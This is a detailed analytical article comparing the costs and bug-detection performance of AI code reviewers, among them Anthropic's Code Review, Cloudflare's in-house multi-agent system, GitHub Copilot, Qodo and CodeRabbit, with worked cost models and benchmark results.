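Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. At launch the average review cost $15 to $25, and Anthropic gave the same range in October. The price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected problems to verify. Cloudflare's in-house reviewer costs about a dollar a run.

A company's average cost may now fall outside that range, because Quick and Deep reviews presumably differ in price. Anthropic advises new customers to start with one repository, set a monthly spending limit and check their average cost before adding more repositories.

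When reviews run matters as much as the price of each one. A company can have Claude review each pull request once, when the author opens it, or again after every push, which is each time the author uploads new commits. In manual mode, a review starts only when someone asks for it by writing "@claude review" in a comment. For a team with 200 pull requests a month and four pushes to each, counting the one that opens it, the bill at $15 to $25 a review would be:

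| When Claude reviews | Reviews a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| On request, for a quarter of pull requests | 50 | $750–$1,250 |
| Once, when the pull request opens | 200 | $3,000–$5,000 |
| At opening, and once more on request before the merge | 400 | $6,000–$10,000 |
| After each of four pushes | 800 | $12,000–$20,000 |

The single review is cheap because Claude sees only the first version. The author then changes it in response to comments, and only the human reviewer checks those changes, which can contain bugs too. A second review just before the merge covers them at half the price of reviewing every push.

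According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, a guide from around the time of the launch, a single "@claude review" comment started a paid review and also signed the pull request up for another after every later push. Since July 2026, the comment has started only one review, and anyone who wants a review after each push must add the word "always". Claude never automatically reviews pull requests from forks, the separate copies that outside contributors usually work in. Someone with write access to the main project has to request each of those reviews, so strangers cannot trigger charges.

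Whether the price is reasonable depends on what the review replaces. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of that engineer's time. Google's developers spent roughly 40 minutes on each change they reviewed, judging by their weekly totals, which would cost about $65 at that rate. One AI review is therefore much cheaper than a human one, but four of them, at $80, are more expensive. As long as a person must approve every change, the company pays for both, so the AI reviews have to justify their price by saving the human reviewer time or by catching bugs that would have cost more later. A single prevented outage might pay for a year of reviews, but the launch figures don't show how many outages the findings prevented.

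A spending limit makes the bill predictable, but once a company reaches it, Claude skips the review and posts a comment explaining why, and the pull request can still be merged without it. Suppose a team opens 200 pull requests a month and sets a monthly limit of $4,000, enough to review them all at $20 each. If its pull requests rise by 35.7%, as they did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, it will open about 271 a month, and the last 71 will get no AI review. The team therefore loses AI reviews in its busiest months, when its human reviewers also have the least time.

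Code Review is available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, though in October it was still unavailable to organisations that forbid Anthropic to retain any of their data. Anthropic is offering eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits for Claude Ship if they claim by 15 January 2027. At $20 a review, $10,000 would cover 500 reviews, but the credits expire 30 days after a customer claims them. The team with 200 pull requests would use only $4,000 if it reviewed each one once, but would spend the whole $10,000 in under three weeks if it reviewed every push.

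## Cloudflare's reviewer at about one dollar a run, and what sets the price

Anthropic charges $15 to $25 for an average review. Cloudflare built its own reviewer and paid an average of $1.19 a run. Both companies have several agents review a change and another agent check the results, so the basic design doesn't explain the difference in price. Cloudflare described its system on 20 April 2026 and published a month of figures detailed enough to show where most of the money went.

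### A coordinator and up to seven specialists

When a Cloudflare engineer opens a merge request in GitLab, a CI job starts a coordinator agent, which starts up to seven specialist reviewers in parallel. Each covers one subject: security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with the company's engineering standards, or AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents. The AGENTS.md reviewer exists because these files go out of date. If a team changes its testing tool and forgets to update the file, coding agents keep writing tests for the old tool.

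Each specialist can search the codebase, and its prompt lists what to report and what to leave alone. The security reviewer looks for problems such as passwords written into the code or ways to bypass a login. It must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions or problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect, and it must not suggest extra layers of defence where the main one is adequate. Cloudflare found these prohibitions the most valuable part of the prompt, because without them the agents produced large numbers of speculative warnings.

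The prohibitions also keep the reviewer from reporting some real bugs. Cloudflare's security reviewer probably could not have reported the TrueNAS bug that Anthropic publicised, because it was in code that the change did not touch.

Specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical problem will cause an outage or give attackers something to exploit. A warning is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an improvement worth considering.

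The coordinator then removes duplicates, speculation, trivial complaints and false positives. It reads the source code to check uncertain findings, then posts a single comment and decides whether to approve.

### When the reviewer blocks a merge

The coordinator approves or blocks each merge request according to a fixed rubric.

| What the coordinator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves, with comments if there are any |
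| Some warnings, but no risk to the live product | Approves with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| A critical problem, or a risk to the live product | Blocks the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately biased the rubric towards approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. Approval therefore depends heavily on the severity label. The online shop's invoice bug causes no outage and gives attackers nothing to exploit, so a specialist might label it a warning. The coordinator would then approve the change, with a comment that invoices might be a hundred times too high, unless it also recognised a risk to the live product.

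Engineers can force an approval, whatever the agents found, by writing "break glass" in a comment. Cloudflare added this override so they could ship urgent fixes, including when a model provider is down. They used it 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests.

The low figure suggests that the reviewer seldom stopped people who badly needed to merge. It is weaker evidence that developers agreed with the findings, because they had an easier way to dismiss one. The system treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the reason and either drops the finding or argues for it.

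Cloudflare has since made more of its engineering standards enforceable. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes a two-stage process. The AI reviewer can mention a newly approved standard immediately, but it withholds approval for violations only after the company has separately promoted that standard to "enforced", which gives teams time to adapt. Over about four months, the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them, or 7%. That is roughly 57,000 violations a month, about six times as many as the standards reviewer found in the first month.

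### Fewer agents for smaller changes

Before any agent starts, a short program sorts each merge request into one of three risk tiers, because a spelling correction doesn't need seven specialists. The program uses no AI and only counts the changed lines and files and checks the file names.

| Tier | Changed lines | Agents | Runs in the first month | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
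| Lite | Up to 100 | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | More than 100 | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

A change to more than 20 files always gets a full review, and so does any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as one in a folder called "auth" or "crypto". The path rule could have triggered a full review of Anthropic's one-line authentication bug, which the line count alone would have put in the trivial tier. But the rule depends on a revealing path, and the file containing the shop's price function probably doesn't have one. A six-line change to that function would then get one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model than usual.

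Full reviews made up 60% of the runs and 85% of the cost, so the tiers save less money than one might expect. If every run had cost the full-tier average of $1.68, the month's bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $156,000. The actual saving is smaller than that difference, because seven agents would use fewer tokens on a ten-line change than on a large one.

In a November update, GitHub added a similar feature to its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review. The new "Adaptive" setting gives routine changes a quick pass (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). In both systems, the tier determines how much an AI reads. Some companies also use tiers to let low-risk changes merge with no person involved.

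### The first thirty days

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. It reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average, first when the author opened it and again as the author pushed fixes. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, according to Cloudflare. A few very large changes raised the average cost to $1.19, but 99% of runs cost less than $4.45.

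The agents produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per run. Cloudflare's breakdown by specialist accounts for 145,207 of them. It omits the general reviewer that handles trivial changes, which may have produced the rest.

| Severity | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7,425 | 5% |
| Warning | 57,536 | 40% |
| Suggestion | 80,246 | 55% |

The code quality reviewer produced 6,460 of the critical findings and the security reviewer produced 484. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of findings rated critical, at 4%, but by its own figures the proportion for the code quality reviewer was 8.6%.

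These totals may count some bugs more than once, because the reviewer must report a problem again when an author pushes new code without fixing it. Cloudflare says the system finds bugs with "impressive accuracy", but it did not publish the share of findings that were correct or the share of bugs the agents missed.

Cloudflare was more specific about the system's weaknesses. The agents lack information about why engineers designed a system as they did, so they can't judge whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can flag changes to an interface that other programs rely on, but can't confirm that all those programs have been updated to match. They also have trouble catching bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Cloudflare concludes that the system does not replace human review, "at least not yet with today's models".

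The second weakness would matter for the shop if another team kept the invoicing program in a separate repository, because the agent could then only warn that something elsewhere might break.

### Where the money went

Cloudflare's reviewer cost about $156,000 for the month, at $1.19 per run or $3.25 per merge request. The cost depends mainly on how much text the agents read and which models they use.

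Cloudflare reserved the most expensive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinator, which weighs the other agents' findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex handled code quality, security and performance. For documentation, releases and AGENTS.md, Cloudflare used Kimi K2.5, a lighter model that it runs on its own computing platform and counts as free. All of these models now have successors, but the practice of matching the model to the job still applies.

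A stronger model doesn't always find many more bugs. In a test by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more of the bugs CodeRabbit had labelled in advance, and cost more to run (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra in code review*).

Caching saved Cloudflare more than its choice of models did. An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model normally reprocesses everything it has read so far. With caching, the provider stores the processed text and charges much less when the next request begins with the same text. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Opus 4.7 at $5 per million tokens of new input. Storing a million tokens in the cache costs $6.25, but reading them back costs $0.50.

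Suppose an agent loads 50,000 tokens of code and then takes 20 steps. Without caching, the model processes a million tokens of input, which costs $5. With caching, the company pays $0.31 to store the code once and $0.48 to read it back 19 times, a total of $0.79.

Cloudflare reports a cache hit rate of 85.7%, which seems to exclude text that the system was storing in the cache for the first time. With that text included, Cloudflare's token figures put the share of all input that came from the cache at about 72%.

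At GitHub's list prices, those tokens would cost about $153,000, close to the $156,000 implied by the average cost per run. The calculation uses Opus 4.7 prices for the top models and Sonnet 4.6 prices for the middle ones. Without caching, the same work would have cost about $384,000. Cloudflare puts its saving from caching lower, at "five figures", but gives no calculation.

More than half of the $153,000 went on storing text in the cache for the first time, so Cloudflare saves money by giving its agents less to read. It removes generated files from the diff before the review, except database migrations, which can contain important changes even when a tool wrote them. It saves the diff of each file separately, so the specialists read only the files relevant to their subject. It also puts the merge request's description and discussion in one file that the specialists share, because copying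 them into seven prompts would mean paying for them seven times.

### Why Anthropic's reviews cost more

Anthropic would have charged a total of $720,000 to $1.2 million to review Cloudflare's 48,095 merge requests once each. That is 4.6 to 7.7 times what Cloudflare spent to review each one an average of 2.7 times. Per run, Anthropic's price is 13 to 21 times as high.

Cloudflare's token counts allow a rough test of how much its savings explain. The figures below remove them one at a time.

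| Version of Cloudflare's system | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| As Cloudflare ran it | $1.19 |
| Without caching | about $2.90 |
| Also with every agent on Opus 4.7 | about $4.40 |
| Also with a full review of every change | about $6.20 |
| Anthropic's average | $15–$25 |

Even without caching, cheaper models or risk tiers, Cloudflare's reviewer would cost less than half Anthropic's minimum. Anthropic presumably caches text too, so its price already reflects those savings. The remaining gap must come mostly from how much work the agents do in each review, whatever margin Anthropic adds, or differences in the code. The shared context file also saves Cloudflare money, but Cloudflare's figures don't show how much.

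The running times suggest that the work differs a lot. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, over five times Cloudflare's median. Cloudflare stops most specialists after five minutes and the code quality reviewer after ten, which limits how many files an agent can trace a problem through. Anthropic says its product "optimizes for depth" and costs more than lighter tools, including another of its own. Part of that price covers verifying suspected problems.

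The $1.19 covers model use but not the pay of the engineers who built and maintain the system. It also includes nothing for Kimi K2.5, which processed 11.7 billion input tokens that month. At Sonnet's list price, Kimi's work would have added about $39,000, or 30 cents a run. A small company without its own computing platform or a team to build the reviewer could not get such a reviewer for $1.19 a run.

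It's unclear which review is better value, because neither company has published the share of bugs its reviewer finds. Anthropic's $20 review may be a bargain if it catches many more serious bugs than Cloudflare's, but most of the money is wasted if it catches about the same number. Comparing how many findings each reviewer reports wouldn't settle this, because Cloudflare tells its agents to ignore whole categories that Anthropic reports.

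### What other services charge

Most commercial reviewers cost closer to Cloudflare's than to Anthropic's. GitLab charges a flat $0.25 for each run of its Code Review Flow, however many model calls the run makes, so a large merge request costs the customer the same as a small one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, replaced the $40 monthly fee per user for its reviewer, Bugbot, with a charge for each run. According to Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026), an average run costs $1.00 to $1.50, and a higher effort setting finds 35% more bugs.

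CodeRabbit still charges per person. VibeTested's *CodeRabbit* (2026) lists three plans at $24, $48 and $72 a month, based on CodeRabbit's price page on 18 November. For a developer who opens 20 pull requests a month, that comes to $1.20 to $3.60 per pull request.

GitHub's Copilot was hard to price until recently. In August, Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* (2026) gave no total for it, because GitHub charges for both tokens and computing minutes and did not disclose which model it used. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) now reports that in GitHub's own tests, the median cost was $0.19 on the Lite setting, $1.18 on Balanced and $7.90 on Max. Balanced has been the default since October, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026).

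| Service | Price per review | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Lite | $0.19 (median) | 4 minutes |
| GitLab Code Review Flow | $0.25 (flat) | not published |
| Copilot Balanced | $1.18 (median) | 4 minutes |
| Cloudflare, in-house | $1.19 (average) | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Cursor Bugbot | $1.00–$1.50 (average) | not published |
| CodeRabbit, at 20 pull requests a month | $1.20–$3.60 | not published |
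| Copilot Max | $7.90 (median) | 12 minutes |
| Anthropic Code Review | $15–$25 (average) | 20 minutes |

These prices may not last. Codacy, which sells a competing reviewer, found that between April and June 2026, three of the five vendors it compared changed how they charge.

GitHub's three settings are the best evidence of what extra money buys, because the same company measured all of them. It estimated that Lite caught 57% of the issues in its tests, Balanced 61% and Max 67%. Max cost more than 40 times as much as Lite and caught ten percentage points more. The comparison is imperfect because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests but Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, which may have been harder or easier.

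The small gain is surprising at first, because Max uses eight reviewers. The news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) explains GitHub's reasoning. If one reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a bug, the chance that at least one of *n* independent reviewers spots it is 1 − 0.4^*n*. That is 84% with two reviewers, 94% with three and 99.9% with eight, yet Max caught 67%.

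The formula fails because the reviewers aren't independent. If a model is poor at detecting a certain bug, running it again won't help, so repeated runs add less after the third. GitHub therefore mixes models from different companies. It tested this on ReviewBench, a set of real pull requests for comparing AI reviewers (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). With a budget of $3 a review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models together caught 66.2%.

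Some of the money also goes on deciding which findings to post. Lite discards any problem that too few reviewers reported. Balanced and Max use another agent to check each finding, and that agent can open files outside the change. In an example from GitHub that 송 recounts, two of three reviewers found a real bug, and one reported a crash that code in another file already prevented. Requiring two reports would keep the bug and discard the false alarm, but requiring three would discard both. On another pull request, the lone reviewer might be right, and only an agent that reads the other file could tell.

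### When a review pays for itself

An AI review is worth running if

*pB* + *h* > *c* + *f*

where *p* is the chance that it catches a bug that would otherwise ship, *B* is what that bug would cost, *h* is the value of the human time it saves, *c* is its price, and *f* is the cost of the time people spend on false positives.

The last term, *f*, can be as large as the price. Suppose a review posts 1.2 findings, as Cloudflare's did, and a quarter of them are false, the rate Pogorelec gives for Copilot Balanced. If a developer who costs $100 an hour needs two minutes to dismiss each false finding, *f* is $1 a review. A reviewer that was free to run but posted three times as many false findings would be more expensive overall than Cloudflare's.

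If *f* is $1 and the review saves no human time, a $1 review has to prevent $2 of damage on average to break even, and a $20 review has to prevent $21.

| | $1 review | $20 review |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs it must catch if each costs $1,000 | 1 in 500 reviews | 1 in 48 reviews |
| Bugs it must catch if each costs $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 reviews | 1 in 476 reviews |
| Human time that would cover the cost without any bugs | 1.2 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

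A $1 review is therefore easy to justify, because saving the human reviewer 75 seconds covers its cost even if it finds no bugs. A $20 review can also pay for itself, but only if it catches expensive bugs or saves a lot of time. Only bugs that would otherwise have shipped count towards *p*. Catching a bug earlier than the tests or the human reviewer would have saves some rework but doesn't prevent an outage.

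A company that already has a $1 reviewer should judge a $20 one by the additional bugs it stops. If each bug that ships costs $1,000, the $20 reviewer has to stop 19 more bugs in every 1,000 reviews to cover the difference in price. Without detection rates for both products, a company can find out whether it does only by running both on the same pull requests.

The cost of catching each additional bug can rise quickly across Copilot's settings. Suppose one pull request in ten contains a bug that would otherwise ship, and each setting catches these bugs at the same rate as other issues. In 1,000 pull requests, Lite would catch 57 of the 100 bugs for $190, or about $3.30 each. Balanced would catch four more for an additional $990, or about $250 each. Max would catch another six for a further $6,720, or $1,120 each.

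On these assumptions, a company whose bugs typically cost $500 should use only Balanced. A payment company whose bugs cost $50,000 should pay for Max on every change, including the ten-line ones that Cloudflare's program would classify as trivial.

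## What tests show AI reviewers catch and miss

The best AI reviewer in a recent test found 72% of the known bugs in a set of open-source pull requests, but results were weaker on private company code (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*). Similar models score below 20% on other tests. Most of the gap comes from differences in what testers count as a problem and how they determine that it was there.

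### Three ways to test a reviewer

One way to test AI reviewers is to plant bugs in code and see which ones they find. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, inserted 580 problems into 100 merged pull requests from real projects, according to its *AI Code Review Benchmarks*. With this method, every product reviews the same code, and the tester knows where each planted bug is. But planted bugs may not resemble the ones that programmers and agents introduce by accident. The original code may also contain bugs that nobody planted, and the test counts a correct report of one as a false positive.

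Bugs from past pull requests are more natural. The online shop's price change would make a good test because the team reverted it after the invoices went out. A tester could give an AI reviewer the original diff and see whether any comment mentions invoicing. But such a test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and if the project is public, the model may have seen the fix during training.

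Testers can also watch live pull requests and check whether the author changes the code after a comment. Live pull requests are plentiful and too new for a model to have memorised. But people ignore some correct comments and follow some wrong ones.

Suppose a live pull request contains ten bugs. The AI reports four of them and raises one false alarm. The author fixes three of the four, postpones the other, and fixes two more that a colleague found. Three of the AI's five comments led to a change, so the test records a precision of 60%, although 80% of the comments were right. The AI had suggested three of the author's five fixes, so the recorded recall is also 60%. The AI actually found 40% of the bugs, but the test doesn't count the four that everyone missed.

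### Incomplete answer keys

Outside live tests, researchers score AI reviewers against an answer key listing the problems in each change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, showed how incomplete such a key can be. They started with 391 problems that human reviewers had raised on 200 pull requests, then had six AI models review the same changes. Eighty engineers checked the models' comments and confirmed another 1,114 problems, so the human reviewers had raised only 26% of the final 1,505.

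An incomplete answer key makes a reviewer's precision look worse than it is. Suppose a change has 20 real problems and the key lists five. A reviewer posts ten comments, and eight are right, but only two of those eight are in the key. Its measured precision is 20%, when its true precision is 80%.

Measured recall can be too high or too low. The reviewer found eight of the 20 problems, so its true recall is 40%. Matching two of the five listed problems happens to give the same figure. If the listed problems were ones that AI finds easily, the reviewer might match four, and measured recall would be 80%. If they depended on knowing the company's business, it might match only one, and measured recall would be 20%.

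AACR-Bench's longer answer key doesn't fully solve this. Nearly three quarters of its entries came from AI models, so it still omits problems that neither the models nor the original reviewers noticed.

Scores on this benchmark are low. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the diff and the author's description, it found 42.9% of the problems with a precision of 8.7%. Inside Claude Code, where it could explore the codebase, it posted about one-nineteenth as many comments. Its precision rose to 39.9%, but it found only 10.1% of the problems. The F1 scores, 14.5% and 16.1%, barely reflect this difference in behavior.

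The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 scored at most 14.6% F1 on AACR-Bench, but it scored 54.2% on MCR-Bench, the benchmark in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), so either number alone could mislead a buyer.

### Martian's Code Review Bench

Martian, an AI company that does not sell a code reviewer, runs the largest public comparison of AI reviewers. It uses a fixed set of 50 past pull requests and a daily sample of live ones from public projects on GitHub. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for the live sample. Once a pull request is merged, a language model lists the AI reviewer's suggestions, lists what the author fixed after the review, and matches the two lists. By November 2026, this had been done for more than 500,000 pull requests.

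Over half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the AI review, and the default ranking leaves those out. The lack of activity could mean that the comments were useless or that nobody read them.

The researchers also asked experts to check the method, and when the experts reached a clear decision, they agreed with the model's matching 85.6% of the time. The experts separately judged 150 comments from 11 products without seeing what the developers had done, and decided that 60.7% described real problems. Roughly four in ten did not, whereas Anthropic's engineers marked 1% or less of their own reviewer's comments as incorrect.

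Aigazine recorded the live scores at the launch in early 2026. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) gives the latest available standings, from 30 July.

| Place by F1 | Launch, early 2026 | 21 March to 20 April | 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CodeRabbit, 51.3% | Cubic, 57.6% | Greptile, 60.8% |
| 2 | Greptile, 50.6% | Qodo, 53.0% | ChatGPT Codex, 59.4% |
| 3 | Gemini, 49.7% | Gemini, 52.8% | Cubic, 58.7% |

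CodeRabbit's score rose from 51.3% to 57.5% between the launch and July, but it fell from first place to fifth as the whole field improved. Greptile's July score combined 76.2% precision with 50.6% recall, which means developers acted on about three quarters of its suggestions, and it had suggested about half of the fixes they made.

The top rankings depend heavily on how much a team values precision over recall. In the spring figures, CodeRabbit ranked first for recall and Greptile second for precision, but neither was in the top five for the other measure. Ten of the 15 products made the top five on at least one of the five measures that Martian published. F1 scores are also typically uncertain by about one point either way, so the 1.4-point gap between first and second in July is small.

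There is good evidence that the live scores respond to real changes in the products. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found eight sudden shifts in the daily scores, and five coincided with updates the vendors announced. When they tested five of the updated products on the fixed set before and after a shift, the fixed-set scores moved in the same direction as the live scores every time.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in the fixed set's answer key, which lists 136 problems. In 41 cases, at least three products from different makers raised the same concern that was not in the key, and many of those the researchers inspected were real bugs. Each of 20 products missed the same six listed problems, four of which were minor matters of style. At least three other entries in the key were wrong or debatable. Across 30 commercial reviewers, median precision was 44.5% and median recall was 46.7%, but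 correcting the key would change both figures.

The two parts rank products similarly on precision, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation for F1 is −0.05, so a product's F1 rank in one part doesn't predict its rank in the other. This is probably because expert annotators list everything they consider wrong, while authors fix what matters to them at the time.

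That disagreement lets more than one vendor claim first place. CodeRabbit announced in March that it had topped the benchmark (Nakatsugawa, 2026, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, on the company's blog). Qodo has also announced first place, with an F1 score of 64.3%. That score presumably comes from the fixed set, because Qodo's live score in the spring was 53.0%.

Martian is more independent than the vendors, but two of the paper's 12 authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose products the paper ranks. The fixed set also builds on data that those companies released. The paper discloses this and says that Martian did its own audit of the data.

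### Publishers that rank themselves first

When a vendor publishes a test, its own product usually wins. Augment, which sells a reviewer based on GPT-5.2, tested seven products on an expanded version of the same 50 pull requests (Utture, 2025, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*).

| Product | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment Code Review | 65% | 55% | 59% |
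| Cursor Bugbot | 60% | 41% | 49% |
| Greptile | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Codex Code Review | 68% | 29% | 41% |
| CodeRabbit | 36% | 43% | 39% |
| Claude Code | 23% | 51% | 31% |
| GitHub Copilot | 20% | 34% | 25% |

Greptile, which created the original set, reported a catch rate of 82% in its own test. That test measured only whether a product found one known bug in each pull request and did not count false alarms. Augment added the other problems it considered real, and Greptile's recall on the longer list was 45%.

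Both companies could have favoured their own products without cheating, because a vendor builds its product and writes its answer key from the same idea of what a good review contains. Augment also checked its additions against what the tested products had reported, which favours problems those products can find.

Qodo's test of Anthropic's Code Review has the same weakness. In March 2026, soon after the launch, Qodo ran Code Review on its 100 altered pull requests and reported that its own competing product scored 12 F1 points higher. The two products had equal precision, but Anthropic's found fewer of the 580 problems. Qodo's production version scored about 68%, which implies that Code Review scored at least 56%.

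The set-up may explain some of the missing points. The 580 problems include violations of each project's coding rules as well as bugs, while Anthropic's Code Review focuses by default on bugs that would break a running product. Qodo also put the rules in AGENTS.md instead of CLAUDE.md or REVIEW.md, so Anthropic's agents may not have treated them as instructions. The test shows that Code Review with its default settings misses many things that Qodo considers worth reporting, but it is much weaker evidence about how well Code Review catches serious bugs.

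Qodo, a competitor with every reason to find false alarms, concluded that Code Review is usually right when it flags something. This is the more useful result because it did not help Qodo. Augment had measured a precision of only 23% for Claude Code three months earlier, but it tested Anthropic's general coding agent, before the company sold a separate review product with its own verification step.

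Qodo's test uses public pull requests, so other vendors can run it. GitLab did so in May and measured an F1 of 50.5% for its own reviewer, enough to rank in the top three of the nine products then on Qodo's list.

### What newer models score

SWR-Bench, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt to test AI reviewers on whole pull requests. The best reviewer it tested scored about 19% F1. *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, published early in 2026, found that agents such as Claude Code and Codex raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

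Later models still score poorly against long answer keys. The winning system, OpenCodeReview, scored at most 25.1% on a test set that is the same size as AACR-Bench and almost certainly the same one. Alibaba researchers helped build both the test and OpenCodeReview. In the same trials, Li and colleagues found that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 had 16% precision and 13% recall.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better on a different task. It found 58% of the bugs in CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues of 1,000 open-source pull requests with one confirmed bug each. AACR-Bench, by contrast, averages 7.5 problems of all kinds per pull request.

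Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs in CRBugBench, and the author of the code fixed them before the merge. The other half got past review, and the researchers traced them back from later fixes. The agent works in a copy of the project with all later history removed and is not told that there is a bug. Three models from different companies then vote on whether any of its first five findings describes the bug.

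Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. Part of the improvement comes from posting more findings, since Opus 5 listed about six in each review and Opus 4.6 about two. When only the top finding in each review is counted, Opus 5 averages 42% and Opus 4.6 averages 36%. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the current figures are probably somewhat higher.

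The 64.2% catch rate for bugs that human reviewers missed matters more than the other half of the result, because people would have stopped the other bugs from shipping anyway. Those reviews cost $3.38 each. If one pull request in ten contained a bug that people missed, a company would pay about $53 for each one caught.

CRBugBench measures only recall, so when Opus 5 posts six findings and one matches the known bug, the score doesn't show whether the other five are real problems or false alarms. The test also favours bugs that someone described clearly and later fixed. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The main results come from GitHub's Copilot agent, which did better than Claude Code with the same models.

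### Whether several reviewers beat one

In 2025, combining several reviews raised F1 on SWR-Bench by up to 44%. This was a relative gain on a low base, enough to take a score from 15% to about 22%.

The gains are small with a stronger model. Yang and colleagues tried several arrangements of GPT-5.6 Sol on CRBugBench. The table averages their results for bugs found before and after the merge.

| Arrangement | Known bugs found | Findings per review | Cost per review |
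|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One agent, then another that improves its review | 59.6% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| A coordinator with sub-agents | 58.5% | 3.6 | $6.44 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | 3.4 | $6.24 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| One agent with instructions to be comprehensive | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 |

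Using several agents beat using one by one to five percentage points, but cost two to five and a half times as much. A single agent with a better prompt beat all the multi-agent setups and cost less than the original single agent. The standard prompt had told the model to report only important findings, and the model seems to have discarded real bugs as a result. The new prompt made little difference for Opus 5, which already reported more findings.

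Combining reviews also produces more findings for a person to read. Five combined reviews posted about 97 more findings per 100 pull requests than one review, and caught about six more of the known bugs. The comprehensive prompt added 150 findings and caught about seven more. Nobody checked how many of the remaining findings were real, so the loss of precision is unknown.

The average combines two opposite results for sub-agents, the arrangement closest to Anthropic's and Cloudflare's. Their detection rate was 3.7 points lower for bugs that human reviewers had caught and 6 points higher for bugs that those reviewers had missed. A company that keeps its human reviewers might reasonably prefer sub-agents for this reason, although the comprehensive prompt did almost as well on the missed bugs at about a quarter of the price.

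Smaller studies have mostly found that extra reviewers add little. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a system of 18 specialised agents with one agent given all 18 sets of instructions, and the single agent did about as well or better. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models. In *Adversarial Review*, programs passed their tests 77% of the time after one review and 75% after two independent reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried many ways of pooling reviewers' verdicts, and the pool it selected only tied with the best single reviewer, at 73.5%.

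*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested whether review by another company's model affected the finished code. The review changed no test result in any of the 40 completed runs, but those runs covered only 12 programming issues, too few to rule out a useful effect.

GitHub saw a larger gain, about five percentage points, from mixing models. In CRBugBench, though, using three different models helped slightly less than running one model three times. Adding a different model helps only if it finds bugs the first one misses and the system keeps those findings.

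The rest of the system matters at least as much as the number of agents. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues built a simple reviewer with 11 specialised sub-agents and ran it on Martian's fixed set with three combinations of models. Each combination found 48 problems, although not the same 48, and the cost of reviewing 50 pull requests ranged from $87 to $491. Without good filtering, the reviewer did worse than most commercial products. Its precision was about 16%, roughly a third of the commercial median.

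Qodo reports that extra agents greatly increased recall without reducing precision, but it measured this on its own test, using an experimental version of its own product.

### What still escapes

AI reviewers usually look in the right file. In CRBugBench, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most failures therefore came from not understanding the code, often because the explanation for the bug was outside that file.

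The shop's invoice bug is typical of what AI reviewers miss. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when it depended on other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. At that ratio, an agent that caught half of the hidden bugs would catch about 72% of the visible ones. Cloudflare had reported a similar weakness in its own system.

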